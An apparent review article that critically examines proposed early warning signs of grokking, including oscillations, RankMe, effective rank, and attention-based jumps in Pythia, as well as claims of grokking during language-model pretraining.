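One study trained two-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Across these settings, a map of the oscillations early in training looked similar to a map of held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one run, the network memorised its training set in under 300 steps and generalised at around step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would save most of the training time.

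The similarity between the two maps does not establish how often a forecast based on oscillations would be wrong. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalising, so the maps could match even if the oscillations added no predictive information beyond those settings. Comparing runs that have the same settings but different random seeds would be a better test. Notsawo and colleagues also note that high learning rates can increase oscillations without leading to generalisation, and they count every run that generalises as grokking, even without a delay.

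The method predicts whether a run will generalise, but not when. To estimate the time t, the researchers fitted a power law, t = ar^(−γ) + b, where r is the training fraction and a, b and γ are fitted constants. They gave up on a run if it had not generalised by 1,000 steps after the predicted time. Some of the runs they counted as failures may therefore have generalised later, especially as the timing can differ between seeds by far more than 1,000 steps.

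### A collapse before every hard task

Billa, who trained six transformers on eight tasks at once, looked for a warning sign in their internal activity. His preferred measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions that activity uses. To calculate it, he ran 200 examples of a task through the network and recorded the activity in the final layer. A standard decomposition splits this activity into independent directions and gives each a strength, called a singular value. If sᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength, then

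RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ).

If four directions each hold 25% of the activity, RankMe is 4. If one holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, RankMe is about 2.6, because most of the activity lies along one direction.

RankMe fell sharply between about steps 200 and 1,000 for every task and model size, then recovered. Billa classed addition, multiplication and the modular task as hard. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before the network learned the task in all 54 cases (these three tasks, six model sizes and three seeds). He therefore calls RankMe a reliable precursor for hard tasks.

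That perfect record is less impressive than it sounds because, in the main runs, the networks learned these tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900, so anything that happened in the first 1,000 steps came earlier. For example, the learning rate finished its initial rise at step 1,000, also before every success. When Billa counted all three difficulty levels, the record fell to 89% in two of the larger models, which learned some easy versions of the hard tasks while RankMe was still falling.

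The record also leaves out failures. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, and Billa excluded that case from the count. Yet RankMe for multiplication collapsed in that model as it did in the others, both before the model learned the two easier levels and before it failed at the hardest one.

The depth of the collapse does not predict the timing either. Early RankMe values put an easy task and a hard task in the right order 93% of the time, but for two easy tasks or two hard tasks they did about as well as guessing. Billa says that the measure does not predict when a task will be learned relative to others. His data also provide little evidence that it predicts whether a task will be learned, since there were almost no failures to compare.

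### A fall in rank that comes afterwards

Mehendale and Chopra applied the same formula to the weights instead of the activity, where the result is called the effective rank. Earlier researchers had seen it fall around the time of grokking, and some had proposed that pressure towards simpler weights causes the jump.

In the 29 transformers that generalised, the effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after held-out accuracy reached 95%. This held whether the jump came early or late, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. The fall began about 1,900 steps before the 95% mark, but in 28 of the 29 runs held-out accuracy had already passed 10% by then. Held-out accuracy would therefore give at least as early a warning of the jump. Without held-out questions, the fall could still help confirm that a network has generalised, since the rank fell by 60%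 on average in these networks and by only 15 to 23% in seven that had memorised without generalising.

To test whether low rank causes the jump, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one set of weights from the start of training. They did this by writing the matrix as a product of two narrower ones, which can change the speed of learning even without a limit. The proper comparison is therefore a network with the same product form and full rank:

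| Weights | Rank limit | Runs that generalised | Mean step, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input | none | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | none | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 or 8 | 0 of 10 | – |

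The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the MLP's input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits allowed it. They still didn't make grokking faster or more reliable. Three of the rows with a limit have a lower average than their control, but these averages include only successful runs, and two of them come from a single run each.

In the separate MLPs, the product form alone cut the time to generalise from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. Adding a rank limit of 32 raised it to about 4,100 steps. That is still about three times faster than the ordinary network, but the proper control is the product form without the limit, and compared with that the limit slowed generalisation. This is fairly strong evidence that low rank is a result of grokking in these networks and not its cause.

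Mehendale and Chopra also checked a wave-based warning sign, which measures how closely the units or the embedding follow single frequencies. It rose before the jump in nearly every transformer that generalised, but it also rose in all seven that did not. Some of those seven might have generalised after the limit of 25,000 steps, which would make their warnings early rather than false. The warnings in five MLPs trained on random labels were false, because those labels had no rule to learn.

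The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues gave more specific information in the same transformers. The restricted loss, which keeps only the important frequencies, had completed half its fall about 2,000 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%. But average held-out accuracy was already above 16% at that halfway point, and calculating the restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

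### Ten copies of the same language model

Researchers usually train a large language model only once, so they can't see how much chance affects when its abilities appear. Baherwani and colleagues studied this effect using Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

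One test asked the model to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in its input. The ability counted as present once the model gave the right next token the highest probability. Some of the smaller models never acquired it in 143,000 steps, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but models of the same size acquired it at quite different times. Three further tests, including one on identifying which person in a sentence receives something, showed the same general pattern.

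The probability of the right answer typically stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump took less than 1% of the run. But each timing comes from a single question, and Baherwani and colleagues note that the exact time varies slightly between questions.

They traced the jumps to attention. For each jump, they took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the ability and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This restored much of the missing performance, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, as in the small transformers of Gopalani and Hu. The method can't forecast a jump, because it needs attention patterns from after the jump.

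Billa looked for an advance signal in Pythia. He screened seven additional benchmarks for an ability that appears late and chose logical deduction, in which the model works out the order of several items from clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. RankMe for this task was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the model scored 24%.

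RankMe has the same weakness here as in the small transformers. It also collapsed within the first 256 steps on all seven standard benchmarks, most of which are much easier. In the 410-million-parameter model, it collapsed on logical deduction at step 32 as well, but accuracy never rose above 28% and later dropped to 4%. The collapse alone could not have shown which of the two models would learn the task.

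### Grokking during pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The model usually sees most of the text only once, so there is no small training set to memorise and no obvious held-out set. Any claim of grokking at this stage therefore depends on how researchers define memorising and generalising.

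In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

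They found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. They grouped training texts by when the loss settled and test questions by when the answers became consistently right, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, test accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model memorised later. They call this local grokking.

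Part of this pattern follows from the method. Questions chosen because the model began to answer them correctly at a certain step will show a jump at that step. The loss on a text can also settle before the model has trained on it, as Li and colleagues point out, so "memorised" means something different here than in modular arithmetic.

They also propose a way to monitor progress without test questions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. During training, the routes of different texts through the experts became more alike, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with test results. But over ten checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with a rising score, so these correlations don't yet show that the routes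 could be used to predict when a jump will happen.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the result comes from pretraining. They also object that the OLMoE study defines grokking from the training loss, without a held-out set. They built a substitute for a held-out set from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

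For each pair, they picked out the shortest phrase that contains the error and the words needed to spot it, such as "the dogs barks" for an agreement error. They counted a pair as seen if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text. They then trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps and compared when accuracy reached 80% on seen and unseen pairs.

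In the main experiment, which used the 60-million-parameter model and three seeds, the seen pairs reached that point first for five types of grammar. For each type, in at least two of the three seeds, the lag was longer than random splits of the same sizes would usually produce. A sixth type showed no lag, and Muckatira and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. The other two model sizes generally showed the same order.

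This is better evidence for delayed generalisation than the OLMoE result, because the models needed no fine-tuning and the comparison has a control. It still falls short of grokking in the original sense. Phrases found in ordinary web text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier even if the model had never seen the exact phrase, and random splits don't rule that out. The "seen" group also includes phrases from anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have seen some of them only after it could already judge them correctly.
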